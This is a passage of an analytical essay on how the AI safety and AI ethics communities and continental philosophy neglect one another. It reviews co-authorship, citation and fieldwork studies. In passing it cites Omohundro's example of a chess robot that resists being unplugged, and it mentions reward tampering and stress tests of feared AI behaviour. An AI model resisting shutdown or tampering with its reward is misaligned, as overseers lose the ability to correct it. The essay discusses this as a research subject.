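Torres predicts that AI safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström used to find it absurd to group safety researchers with people who want to build AI as fast as possible, but after reading Torres he granted that there were signs in favour of doing so. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept racing, and until about 2022 safety researchers rarely spoke of slowing down for fear of seeming like Luddites.

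In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is informative. It is useful for tracing who knew whom in the 1990s, but it covers both people who want to halt the development of superintelligence and people trying to build it, so it cannot be used to predict what someone will want to do about AI.

In *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, a philosopher describes TESCREAL as neoreaction that "leans analytic", and the "dark enlightenment", the anti-democratic current around Nick Land, as neoreaction that "leans continental". Neoreactionaries reject democracy and equality, which fits badly with a movement that grew partly out of Singer's argument for helping the distant poor. There have been reactionaries among the rationalists, but the LessWrong post *In defense of philosophy* cites them as an example of the "kind of crazy" subgroups that every community has. The philosopher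 sees the analytic–continental divide as mainly "a relation of power and privilege", which is close to what DeLong said about continental philosophers.

### The distraction dispute

The most common complaint from AI ethicists is that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. Häggström quotes Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, who wrote that such talk "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that made the same objection. Some critics suspect that companies raise the subject to create this distraction.

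Häggström had expected both sides to accuse each other equally. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers mostly complained about being told to stop. He then examined the assumption behind the complaint:

- If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics.
- If alarm about extinction makes people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, ethics may gain as well.

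Which of these happens is an empirical question, and Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics and found a substantial increase over the rest of 2023 after that spring's open letters. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

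Neither study settles the matter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just made AI famous, and that alone could have raised attention to ethics. People in an experiment can also support two causes without giving anything up for either. Häggström claims only that critics have been too certain of the harm, and the studies support that claim.

Richards and colleagues also object that governments pass a limited number of laws, and that some of these laws conflict. Counts of attention cannot answer this objection, because AI ethics could gain attention and still lose the argument over a particular law. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly might help keep dangerous systems under control, but it could also make companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

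Häggström thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether the risk is real. If the risk is what the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", money should go elsewhere. He complains that AI ethicists seldom explain what is wrong with the arguments for the risk, and then guesses at psychological reasons for their attitude. Speakers who often joke about the *Terminator* films may come to believe their own jokes, and people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to think about a danger that would kill everyone. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. His explanation also resembles what he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, because it explains why people hold a view instead of answering their arguments.

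Häggström guesses that safety researchers, his own side, may have made the danger sound remote by often appealing to the vast number of future lives at stake. He still accepts the argument, but in public he now prefers to stress that AI could kill people alive today within years.

### Who writes polemics

Attacks win their writers an audience online. Adelstein reports that his first post reached 30,000 readers and brought him about 500 new subscribers. Kriss, in *What's the point of words?*, observes that people have mocked one long sentence of Butler's for twenty-seven years, and that it may now be the most widely read sentence Butler wrote. Many of those readers know nothing else about Butler's work.

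Some of these writers admit they have read little continental philosophy, so their contempt is good evidence of neglect but weak evidence about the books. The LessWrong author who defended philosophy against Muehlhauser also admitted not having read enough continental philosophy to judge how much of it was worthless. Singal says he avoids Derrida because he finds him obscure, so in his case a difference in style did cause the neglect. These cases don't show how common this reason is.

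*In Defense of Obfuscation* is a better guide to ordinary opinion. Høeg attended a congress on moral philosophy at Oxford, where nearly all the philosophers agreed that clarity is good and obscurity bad. The American philosopher Michael Zimmerman used passages from Sartre as a cautionary example, though he conceded that analytic philosophers can be incoherent too. These philosophers were not competing for subscribers, so their agreement suggests that Adelstein exaggerated a standard many analytic philosophers hold. Most of the neglect probably comes from philosophers who never think about the other tradition and write no polemics.

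## Publication and citation counts

When philosophers ignore a tradition, their neglect shows in the works they cite and the people they write with. Researchers have counted citations and co-authorships within AI research and within philosophy, but apparently never between the two fields.

### Who writes with whom

The largest count is *Mind the Gap!*, by the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, which measures how often people in AI safety collaborate with people in AI ethics. Starting from 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences since 2020, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They called a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the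 ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors in the same way and dropped those with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people.

A small invented network illustrates what they measured. Ann, Ben and Cara work on safety, and each has written papers with the other two. Dev, Eva and Finn work on ethics and have done the same. Cara and Dev have also written a paper together, so the network has seven pairs of coauthors.

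- Homophily is the share of collaborations that stay within a field. Here it is 6 out of 7, or 86%.
- The shortest path between two people is the smallest number of collaborations that links them. Ann reaches Ben in one step, but she needs three to reach Finn, through Cara and Dev.
- Bridge concentration is the share of shortest paths between the fields that include the best-connected people. Cara and Dev have three co-authors each and the others have two. All nine paths between safety and ethics include both of them, so their share is 100%.

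These numbers mean little without a comparison. One way to get one is to keep the collaborations fixed and assign the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random many times. In the invented network, two co-authors would then share a label 40% of the time on average, so 86% is well above chance.

Among the real authors, homophily was 83.1%, significantly more than chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller conclude that over four in five collaborations stay within one field. They also give separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), and from these one can work out which collaborations they counted:

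1. If 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety, there are 2.77 of these for every one that crosses to ethics.
2. If 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within ethics, there are 2.14 of these for every one that crosses.
3. The overall share is then (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

The result matches the published total, leaving no room for collaborations that involve mixed authors, so the calculation must have excluded them. Mixed authors are 51% of the 4,564. In the invented network, a single ethics keyword in one of Cara's papers could make her a mixed author. Her three collaborations would then be excluded, the other four would all be within a field, and homophily would rise to 100% although the collaborations themselves had not changed. The 83% figure therefore describes only authors classified as specialists. Some specialists may have been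 classified as mixed, because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation".

Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but they measured authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so almost all of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors rather than from a division between safety and ethics.

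The evidence from distances between researchers is also mixed. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But ethics researchers are loosely connected even among themselves, with only 15.0% of their pairs within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers.

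The gap between specialists is real, though smaller than the summary suggests. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because citations are noisy and hard to interpret. This makes their data less useful for explaining why people neglect each other's books, since someone can read Heidegger for years without writing a paper with a Heideggerian.

In 2026, doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship within AI safety, using 200 papers by 1,815 authors. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, held together largely by people who had moved between universities and companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the most papers but collaborated less widely than the leading universities. The students picked the papers by hand, from sources such as LessWrong and expert reading lists, to capture what practitioners regard as their canon. The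 sample can therefore show how well the field is connected internally but not where its borders are, because it would leave out a critic of technology whom practitioners never read.

### What the papers are about

Two groups that never write together may still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Their 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. No conference publishes only on AI safety, so they took their 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from the publications of individual researchers and 35 organisations. These organisations included Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes and RAND, whose war games Marcuse had attacked.

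One of them then read every abstract and assigned it up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Only ethics papers dealt much with climate injustice, the management of workers by algorithm, or people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Tampering with an AI system's reward signal and self-improving systems came up almost entirely in safety papers. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never did.

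The two sides also shared worries about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and both tried to teach machines human preferences. Their reasons often differed. Ethics researchers wanted explanations of an AI system's decisions so that someone could be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also converted each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The two fields have grown more alike by this measure, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They warn that part of the recent change may come from authors using AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

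They distinguish four ways of dealing with the tensions between the fields:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the differences, often in the name of neutrality.
- Compartmentalized coexistence means sharing conferences and committees while each side pursues its own agenda.
- Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements openly and working together on the problems that both sides have.

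They recommend the last of these. They concede that confrontation has its uses, because it can expose assumptions that polite cooperation would hide.

All four categories describe people who know that the other side exists. Even disengagement is defined as a deliberate refusal. Gebru, Torres and Häggström, for example, know one another's fields well enough to argue. Most AI risk writers don't mention Anders or Jonas, but there is no sign that they are refusing to engage with them, and not having heard of someone would need a fifth category.

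The growing similarity is also compatible with neglect, since two people who had never read each other's work could write very similar abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that fields which merely coexist tend to rediscover each other's concepts without citing them, and they counted subjects, not citations.

### The size of the two camps in philosophy

About 80% of philosophers identify as analytic, according to the PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. In the second survey, 1,430 of 1,785 respondents chose "analytic" and 113 chose "continental". At about a hundred leading departments where the two surveys can be compared, the continental share fell from 3.8% to 1.8%. Someone who learns philosophy from colleagues in such departments will hear little about Heidegger, even if none of them is hostile to him.

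Hanna takes the figures as proof that analytic philosophy dominates the profession worldwide. They don't show this, because outside the main English-speaking countries the organisers invited only philosophers who publish in English. Only ten respondents worked in France. The organisers also left out questions from non-analytic traditions because they could not find any that were familiar to enough respondents and suited to multiple choice.

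Another project, reported in Daily Nous' *A New Topography of Philosophy* (2022), grouped American and other English-speaking doctoral programmes by their graduates' specialisms and by the keywords people chose to describe the programmes. The programmes divided into 87 that leaned analytic and 40 that leaned continental, with a good deal of overlap. A division into three fitted better, because 15 programmes in the philosophy of science separated from the analytic group. Of the 40 continental programmes, only 15 centred on phenomenology and critical theory, while 17 specialised in the history of philosophy and 8 in applied ethics, gender and politics. A count of continental philosophers based on this grouping would therefore include some medical ethicists.

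### What philosophy journals cite

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Continental/Analytic Divide Is Alive and Well in Philosophy*, counted how often famous names appear in four leading journals: *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Journal of Philosophy* and *Noûs*. Of the 1,760 articles they published from 2000 to 2019, 48 (2.7%) mentioned Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault or Derrida, even in passing. In the 2010s, 5 of 764 articles in the four journals mentioned Heidegger, compared with 1,474 of 26,084 in the other philosophy journals in the same archive.

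| | Four leading journals | Other philosophy journals |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning Heidegger, 2010s | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Articles mentioning Frege, recent decades | about 20% | about 6% |
| Articles mentioning Nietzsche, recent decades | about 1% | about 5% |

Until the 1940s or 1950s, the leading journals of the time mentioned Nietzsche and Frege about as often as other journals did. A clear gap opened in the 1960s or 1970s, which fits Verhaegh's finding that Princeton started using "continental" as a category in the late 1960s.

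*Analytic/Continental divide in the journals* (Leiter Reports, 2022) traces part of the gap to what the journals publish. Of the four, only *Philosophical Review* regularly publishes on historical figures, and Frege appears where Nietzsche does not because he still matters to current work on logic and language. A reader added that mentions of Frege rose soon after English translations of his work came out in 1950 and 1952, which supports a rival explanation, that a lack of English translations keeps philosophers out of these journals. Schwitzgebel had considered whether the journals' neglect of ethics might be the cause, since some continental philosophers were most influential there. He searched *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and found only 38 mentions of the five names in seventeen years. This counts against the ethics explanation, because continental philosophers are scarce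 even in the journals closest to the moral side of AI risk thought.

Healy (2013), in *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy*, took 2,200 articles from the same four journals and connected two works whenever an article cited both. Works that many articles cite together form a cluster, which usually corresponds to a debate. The two most important works were Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* and David Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds*, both about possibility and necessity. Among the roughly 500 most cited works, those in ethics and political philosophy had no connection to the main network. Analytic philosophers in different specialisms therefore also neglect one another's references, even though they have no dispute over style.

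In *A short and informal replication of Petrovich and Buonomo 2018*, Noichl (2019) repeated a similar study of analytic philosophy that used five journals, including Healy's four. *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas* (2018) reports an original sample of 4,966 papers. Maps based only on analytic journals can show how analytic philosophy is organised, but not how far it is from continental journals.

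A map of 68,152 philosophy articles, grouped by the sources they share, suggests that people overstate the divide. Continental philosophy forms a recognisable cluster, with links to work on justice and society and to the history of science. Analytic philosophy splits into specialisms instead of forming a single cluster, and the gap between epistemology and the philosophy of science looks comparable to the analytic–continental one. The map excludes articles with three or fewer citations, and almost all of those it includes are in English. The continental philosophers it covers are therefore mostly ones who already write for English-speaking readers.

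Schwitzgebel's count and the broader map are compatible, because continental philosophy can have many connections to the rest of the discipline and still be almost absent from the most prestigious journals. For AI risk thought, those journals may matter more, since Oxford's philosophy faculty expected Bostrom's institute to hire people with conventional elite credentials.

### Counting the style of arguments

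Two studies tried to measure style directly. Lana (2020), in *Analytic and Continental Philosophy*, compared two analytic journals with two continental ones from 1980 to 2018, using a list of words such as "argue", "objection", "assume" and "criterion". The analytic journals used these words far more often, while the continental journals had a richer vocabulary. Lana chose the words because they fit the usual picture of analytic philosophy, so the result confirms a stereotype about vocabulary but does not show which tradition argues more.

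Mizrahi (2021), in *The analytic-continental divide in philosophical practice*, searched 53,260 texts for types of argument and found no significant differences between the two traditions' journals. The two results together suggest that continental philosophers argue in much the same ways but announce it less often. That would fit Williams's view that the two sides differ in habits and not in principle, and would explain why Adelstein had trouble finding premises in Butler. Searching by wording could miss differences in how good or explicit the arguments are, so Mizrahi's result is strongest as evidence against the claim that continental philosophers do not argue at all.

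### What nobody has counted

None of these datasets contains both AI risk thought and continental philosophy of technology. Roytburg and Miller used only conference papers, so they left out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is a book, and everything on LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded journals on the philosophy of AI, as well as blog posts, which usually lack the necessary data about authors and dates. They also didn't examine the fields' philosophical worldviews, which they thought would require sociological and anthropological research. The maps of philosophy contain hardly any work on technology, and they include books only as works that articles cite, although Heidegger's former students made most of their case in books.

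A study of the claim would need at least two bodies of writing. For AI risk thought, it could start with the 35 organisations that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used, and add the main books and the posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Bloggers often cite by linking, so a program could collect the links in these posts. For continental philosophy, it would need books and articles on technology since the 1950s, in German, French and English. Coders should sort the writers by how they argue, without seeing their names.

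The study needs German- and French-language sources because English-language journals alone give a one-sided picture. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that leading Chinese- and Spanish-language philosophy journals, unlike the elite English-language ones, cite work from several languages. When philosophers outside the English-speaking world cite recent work in a foreign language, they tend to cite work in English. A German critic of technology may therefore have cited Bostrom without being cited by Bostrom's colleagues. The study should also record when each work first appeared in English, so that readers do not blame analytic philosophers for ignoring books they could not read.

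Collecting the references is now feasible but laborious. Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, found that this open database contains everything in the commercial database Scopus and more, but that its records are often incomplete or inaccurate. Errors matter when the expected numbers are small. Healy's data, from a commercial database, included twelve citations that wrongly credited Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* to Christine Korsgaard. *A Computational Analysis and Visualization of In-Text Reference Networks Across Philosophical Texts* (2025) records the philosophers named in a text, with or without a formal reference, which is a useful method for books. Language models could do much of the reading. Daily Nous reports that Michael Prinzing used one to examine the citations in 38,442 philosophy articles, and then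 classified the most cited sources by hand.

The hardest part is deciding how many citations to expect. Suppose someone collects 1,000 papers on AI risk and finds that five mention Heidegger. About seven would mention him at the rate of the four leading philosophy journals, and about 57 at the rate of other philosophy journals, so AI risk writers would look like typical elite analytic philosophers, as the claim about the divide predicts. But many of them trained as computer scientists. If about five in 1,000 computer science papers on other subjects also mentioned Heidegger, AI risk writers might only be citing as computer scientists do. The study therefore needs a baseline from both professions, weighted by how many AI risk writers come from each.

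The comparison also needs more than 1,000 papers. If a sample of that size is expected to contain seven mentions of Heidegger, chance alone will often produce anything from two to twelve. The sample could distinguish five mentions from 57, but not elite analytic philosophers from computer scientists if both groups rarely mention him.

Heidegger is only one author, so the study should compare whole literatures on technology that differ in language and tradition:

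| Literature on technology | Available in English | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Bunge and other analytic philosophers | Yes | Analytic |
| Heidegger, Marcuse and other continental philosophers | Yes | Continental |
| Continental works without a translation | No | Continental |
| Historians of technology | Yes | Neither |

These literatures differ in size, so raw counts would mislead. A fairer measure is the share of AI risk writers' references that go to a literature, divided by the share it receives from scholars of technology in general. For example, if continental works available in English get 10% of the references in that wider scholarship and 1% of those in AI risk writing, the ratio is 0.1. If historians of technology also had a ratio of 0.1, AI risk writers would be ignoring outsiders in general, and the analytic–continental divide would explain little. If historians and analytic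 philosophers both had ratios near 1, the divide would be a much better explanation. A lower ratio for untranslated works than for translated ones would suggest that language is a barrier.

The study would have to count citations in both directions, with a time limit that allows for slow publishing. A continental book that came out in 2015 could hardly have discussed *Superintelligence*, published the year before. The study should also count hostile references, since an attack on Heidegger that quotes him still shows that the critic has looked at his work. Such references are common in philosophy. *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas* mentions an analysis of four humanities journals in which the philosophy journal's citations were the most negative.

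Even a perfect citation count would not show why an author left a work out. The author might have thought it worthless, found it too hard to read, or never heard of it. Interviewers can ask authors for their reasons, and some have questioned people in AI safety about reading and influence.

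## Interviews and fieldwork on the AI safety community

Much of the interviewing and observation of AI safety researchers draws on science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific and technical knowledge and how it gains authority. STS scholars read Foucault, but they also observe laboratories and read engineers' papers, so they could carry ideas between continental theory and AI risk thought even if the philosophers on each side never cite the other.

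### What science and technology studies borrowed

One of the field's main concepts is "epistemic culture", which the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). It means the habits, tools and social arrangements through which people in a field come to know what they know. Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in very large teams and spent much of their time studying the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at their own benches, and when a procedure failed they usually tried a variation without finding out why. Both groups did good science, but they had different standards for trusting a result.

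STS scholars took some of their questions from continental philosophy. Foucault had studied how prisons and clinics produced knowledge about the people inside them, and his readers in STS ask which institutions make a statement count as true. Phenomenology reached STS through the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had read Husserl and studied the unspoken know-how that people rely on at work. Lucy Suchman drew on Garfinkel and influenced the AI researcher Philip Agre. Bruno Latour, a French philosopher turned anthropologist, spent two years in a Californian laboratory in the 1970s. He described how a conjecture lost its qualifications, paper by paper, until scientists treated it as a fact.

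But Latour had little patience with Heidegger's view of technology. STS also draws on the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor, who relied heavily on Wittgenstein. Someone can train in STS and absorb very little continental philosophy.

### Ahmed and colleagues on AI safety

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal *First Monday*. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed a tightly knit group of people interested in effective altruism and AI. When the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving such people large sums in 2022, she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

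In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of Overthink, a podcast by two philosophers, Ahmed describes the team's sources. They began with grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, to find out who did AI safety work and what they had studied. They then examined 80,000 Hours, a careers site for effective altruists, and the community's web forums. In a second project, they asked people working on alignment what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress. The 2024 study therefore seems to rest more on documents than on interviews.

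Its main claim is that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists four mechanisms that sustain it:

- **Online community-building.** Forums and career advice bring people in. 80,000 Hours recommends causes that are important, tractable and neglected, and it argued that AI ethics had plenty of workers while the risk of extinction had almost none. Ahmed thinks the money has since made the word "neglected" untrue.
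- **Forecasting.** People in the community predict when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do. Organisations close to them run their own surveys and pass the percentages to journalists and policymakers.
- **Research papers.** Researchers post work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for work on questions they choose. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its own probability estimates about AI.

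Other fields have each of these. Physicists post papers before review, and mathematicians compete for prizes. AI safety was unusual because a few donors funded much of all four at once. This description is already out of date, since *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The prize is also some evidence against the charge of insularity, because it rewarded people for disagreeing with the funder. But the funder chose the question and judged the answers, and people who thought probabilities were the wrong way to discuss extinction had no answer to submit.

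The claim that the community is coherent is less well supported than the account of how it recruits. Ahmed herself repeatedly met people who wore effective altruist clothing and said they liked the community but did not accept all its ideas. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with experts in the field, found more disagreement than the interviewer had expected with the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant at a leading AI company reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, which their managers encouraged, while many of the academics had hardly considered it.

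Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that it is hard to dismiss the community as insular because its members come from many countries and disciplines. He reaches this conclusion partly by counting people who have never called themselves members, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has mocked fears of superintelligence in print.

A weaker version of Ahmed's claim survives these objections. Particle physicists constantly disagree but share an epistemic culture because they agree on how to settle disagreements. In AI safety, people with opposite forecasts argue on the same forums and state their beliefs as probabilities. Some insiders worry about the social side of this shared culture. For *The Seeker's Game*, an effective altruist visiting Berkeley in February 2023 asked people, most of them involved in alignment, which opinions they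 found hard to voice.

Ahmed also told Hendrix that forum users had advised one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If this is common, outsiders will underestimate how much of the field shares that origin. Ahmed compares this practice unfavourably with the disclosures researchers make when the tobacco industry pays them.

The study's own publication had a similar weakness. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, had looked for unpublished papers about power, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf recalls that earlier reviewers had called such papers too negative or too general about people. The editors may be right that computing conferences are hostile to criticism, but having sympathetic authors judge each other's work is close to what Ahmed found in AI safety. The same issue included Gebru and Torres's paper on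 TESCREAL.

Someone shared the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The post drew three comments, none of which discussed whether the study was right. One reader complained of large blocks of text and could not find the main point. The poster replied that it was not their paper. Another comment was about making abstracts easier to read on the site.

Three comments are weak evidence, and many posts get none. But these readers had the text in English on their own site, so neither language nor access kept them from answering it. The complaint about the prose fits the claim about style, except that the prose was ordinary American social science, very different from Derrida's.

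### A German reading of 81 papers

Technology assessment began as advice to legislators about the consequences of new technology. *AI going rogue?* (2026), by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, examines the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They did the work at an institute in Karlsruhe, one of the main German centres of technology assessment. According to the record of the 2025 preprint, the German research ministry funded it through a project on whether uncontrollable AI is an existential risk.

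Technology assessors forecast effects when they can, and write scenarios when several outcomes are possible but few enough to list. Bareis and colleagues think neither method works for AI beyond human control, because there are too many possible futures and nobody can verify or refute them. They therefore take a hermeneutic approach, reading predictions as texts written in the present and asking what the writers take for granted, what they leave out, and what effect their metaphors and numbers have.

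They borrow a criticism from the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who attacked what he called "speculative ethics" in a 2007 article on nanotechnology. The mistake he had in mind goes roughly like this:

1. If a technology could one day do a certain thing, people would face a certain problem.
2. People therefore face this problem and must deal with it now.

The "if" disappears between the two steps, which Nordmann called a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". An analytic philosopher would recognise this as a bad inference, and anyone who argues that AI will escape control because it might makes this mistake. Carlsmith does not, whatever one thinks of his figures, because he kept every condition and gave each a probability.

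Rebecca Roache, an Oxford philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute, answered the German critic of technology Nordmann in 2008 in *NanoEthics*, the same journal where he had published in English. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, whether or not it is speculative. Their exchange shows that the neglect was not total.

Bareis and colleagues chose their papers in four steps:

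1. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 items.
2. They removed 45 duplicates, which left 188.
3. They read the abstracts and kept 110 papers in English that dealt mainly with existential risk and AI.
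4. They dropped another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three had read each of the 81 that remained.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, through the Turing test or victories at chess and Go. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or free will, and assume that these will appear as algorithms improve. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The criticism of such papers is fair, but the main argument for AI risk does not need these assumptions. For example, Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged even though it has no inner life. Bareis and colleagues also quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, who defines the danger by abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

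They found calculations of dates and probabilities throughout the literature and argue, borrowing a phrase from Porter's work on numbers, that such figures turn authors into experts. Their most original finding is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, investment, infrastructure or political support that advanced AI would need, so AI appears to become more capable by itself.

Among the exceptions, one paper compares AI beyond human control with the market, a machine that already pursues only a return on capital. Another, by David Thorstad, argues that progress in AI will run into physical limits and increasingly difficult research. Bareis and colleagues say that computer scientists and "some analytical philosophers" dominate the field, yet Thorstad is an analytic philosopher who has worked at Oxford. AI has advanced quickly since their search, which weakens Thorstad's forecast.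 Bareis and colleagues' demand that writers state their material assumptions is still reasonable.

This finding depends heavily on which texts they read. Carlsmith's first two premises are about whether advanced AI will be affordable and whether people will have incentives to build it. Richards and colleagues wrote at length about mines, factories and power plants. The sample included only journal articles, which excluded Carlsmith's report, the magazine essay by Richards and colleagues, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

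Bareis and colleagues knew that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They chose the databases because they expected indexed journals to have checked the quality of the arguments. They admit that critics seem to publish elsewhere, but so do many of the strongest defenders. The restriction to English also excluded any German-language work, including work from their own field.

They recommend turning attention from the worst possible outcome to how companies and governments build and use AI today. They offer a checklist for readers of alarming papers, with questions such as whether the subject changes from AI to artificial general intelligence partway through, whether benchmarks are the only evidence of progress, and whether the authors have a financial or political interest in the alarm. These questions could also be useful for reading LessWrong posts.

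Bareis and colleagues' conclusion that the feared futures are "wishful worries" is much less secure. The phrase comes from the historian David Brock and means problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present. Weak arguments in 81 papers do not show that the danger is implausible, especially since Bareis and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures.

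Some safety researchers now run experiments meant to show early forms of the behaviour they fear. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, studies how such "stress tests" and "existence proofs" make speculative risks tangible. An experiment on one model cannot settle what a future model will do, but it gives critics results to examine as well as rhetoric.

Bareis and colleagues' method depends on close reading, but they misdescribe longtermism. They say that longtermists consider future lives more valuable than present ones, whereas most longtermists count lives equally and stress how many may lie in the future. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move the existential risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking, although in 2023 he had called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error.

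### What gets across

Some philosophers have learned about the AI safety community from STS scholars. The two hosts of the podcast Overthink interviewed Ahmed, were interested in her account of who funds AI safety and how it recruits, and came away thinking that the risks may be overblown. Early in the episode, one host correctly explained that Bostrom's paperclip machine is indifferent to people and has no wish to dominate them. After the interview, the other objected that AI lacks freedom and could not cause extinction without it. By then the hosts were no longer discussing Bostrom's argument, only describing the people who believe it.

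Continental philosophy also gets little attention in this research. Ahmed's stated influences include Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied builders of AI systems in the 1980s and 1990s, and a critical essay on effective altruism by the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan. She does not mention Heidegger or Anders. One of the 81 papers in the German review applies the thought of Romano Guardini, a Catholic philosopher in Germany who wrote about technology before Heidegger did. Bareis and colleagues cite that paper mainly as an example of defining intelligent machines as sentient.

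Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, similarly adopted ideas from phenomenology but often sidelined or misread the interpretive methods that went with them, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026).

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents in every discipline wanted more evidence about how AI affects people, but the technical researchers tended to value interviews and experiments with people less and collaborated less across disciplines. Several technical interviewees criticised the habit of reducing harm to a single score, but they had volunteered and were probably more sympathetic to this criticism than their colleagues.

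Published AI safety research rarely uses such methods. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 1% studied people, and 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Most of that period came before Ahmed's study appeared, so the figures cannot show whether anyone responded to it.

Bo and colleagues write that AI safety has broadened in response to critics, among them Ahmed, to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. This is doubtful in Ahmed's case, because two of the three works they cite as examples appeared in 2022 and 2023. New government money and the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain the change. There is some curiosity about fieldwork. In 2026 Qureshi of 80,000 Hours interviewed the journalist Jasmine Sun, who attends Silicon Valley's AI parties and conferences and calls her work an "anthropology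 of disruption".

A more detailed proposal for reform came from engineering. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles for safety research, including independent verification, and draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

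Ahmed asked how a community gains authority, whereas Navaie asks how an outsider could audit a paper. Navaie calls the underlying stance Popperian, after Karl Popper, who debated Adorno at Tübingen, and takes the ideal of good science from the American sociologist Robert Merton. Engineers can follow rules like these without reading any continental philosophy. So far Navaie has tried the scoring system on eight papers and published a plan for validating it.

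## A case study of Heidegger in the AI laboratories

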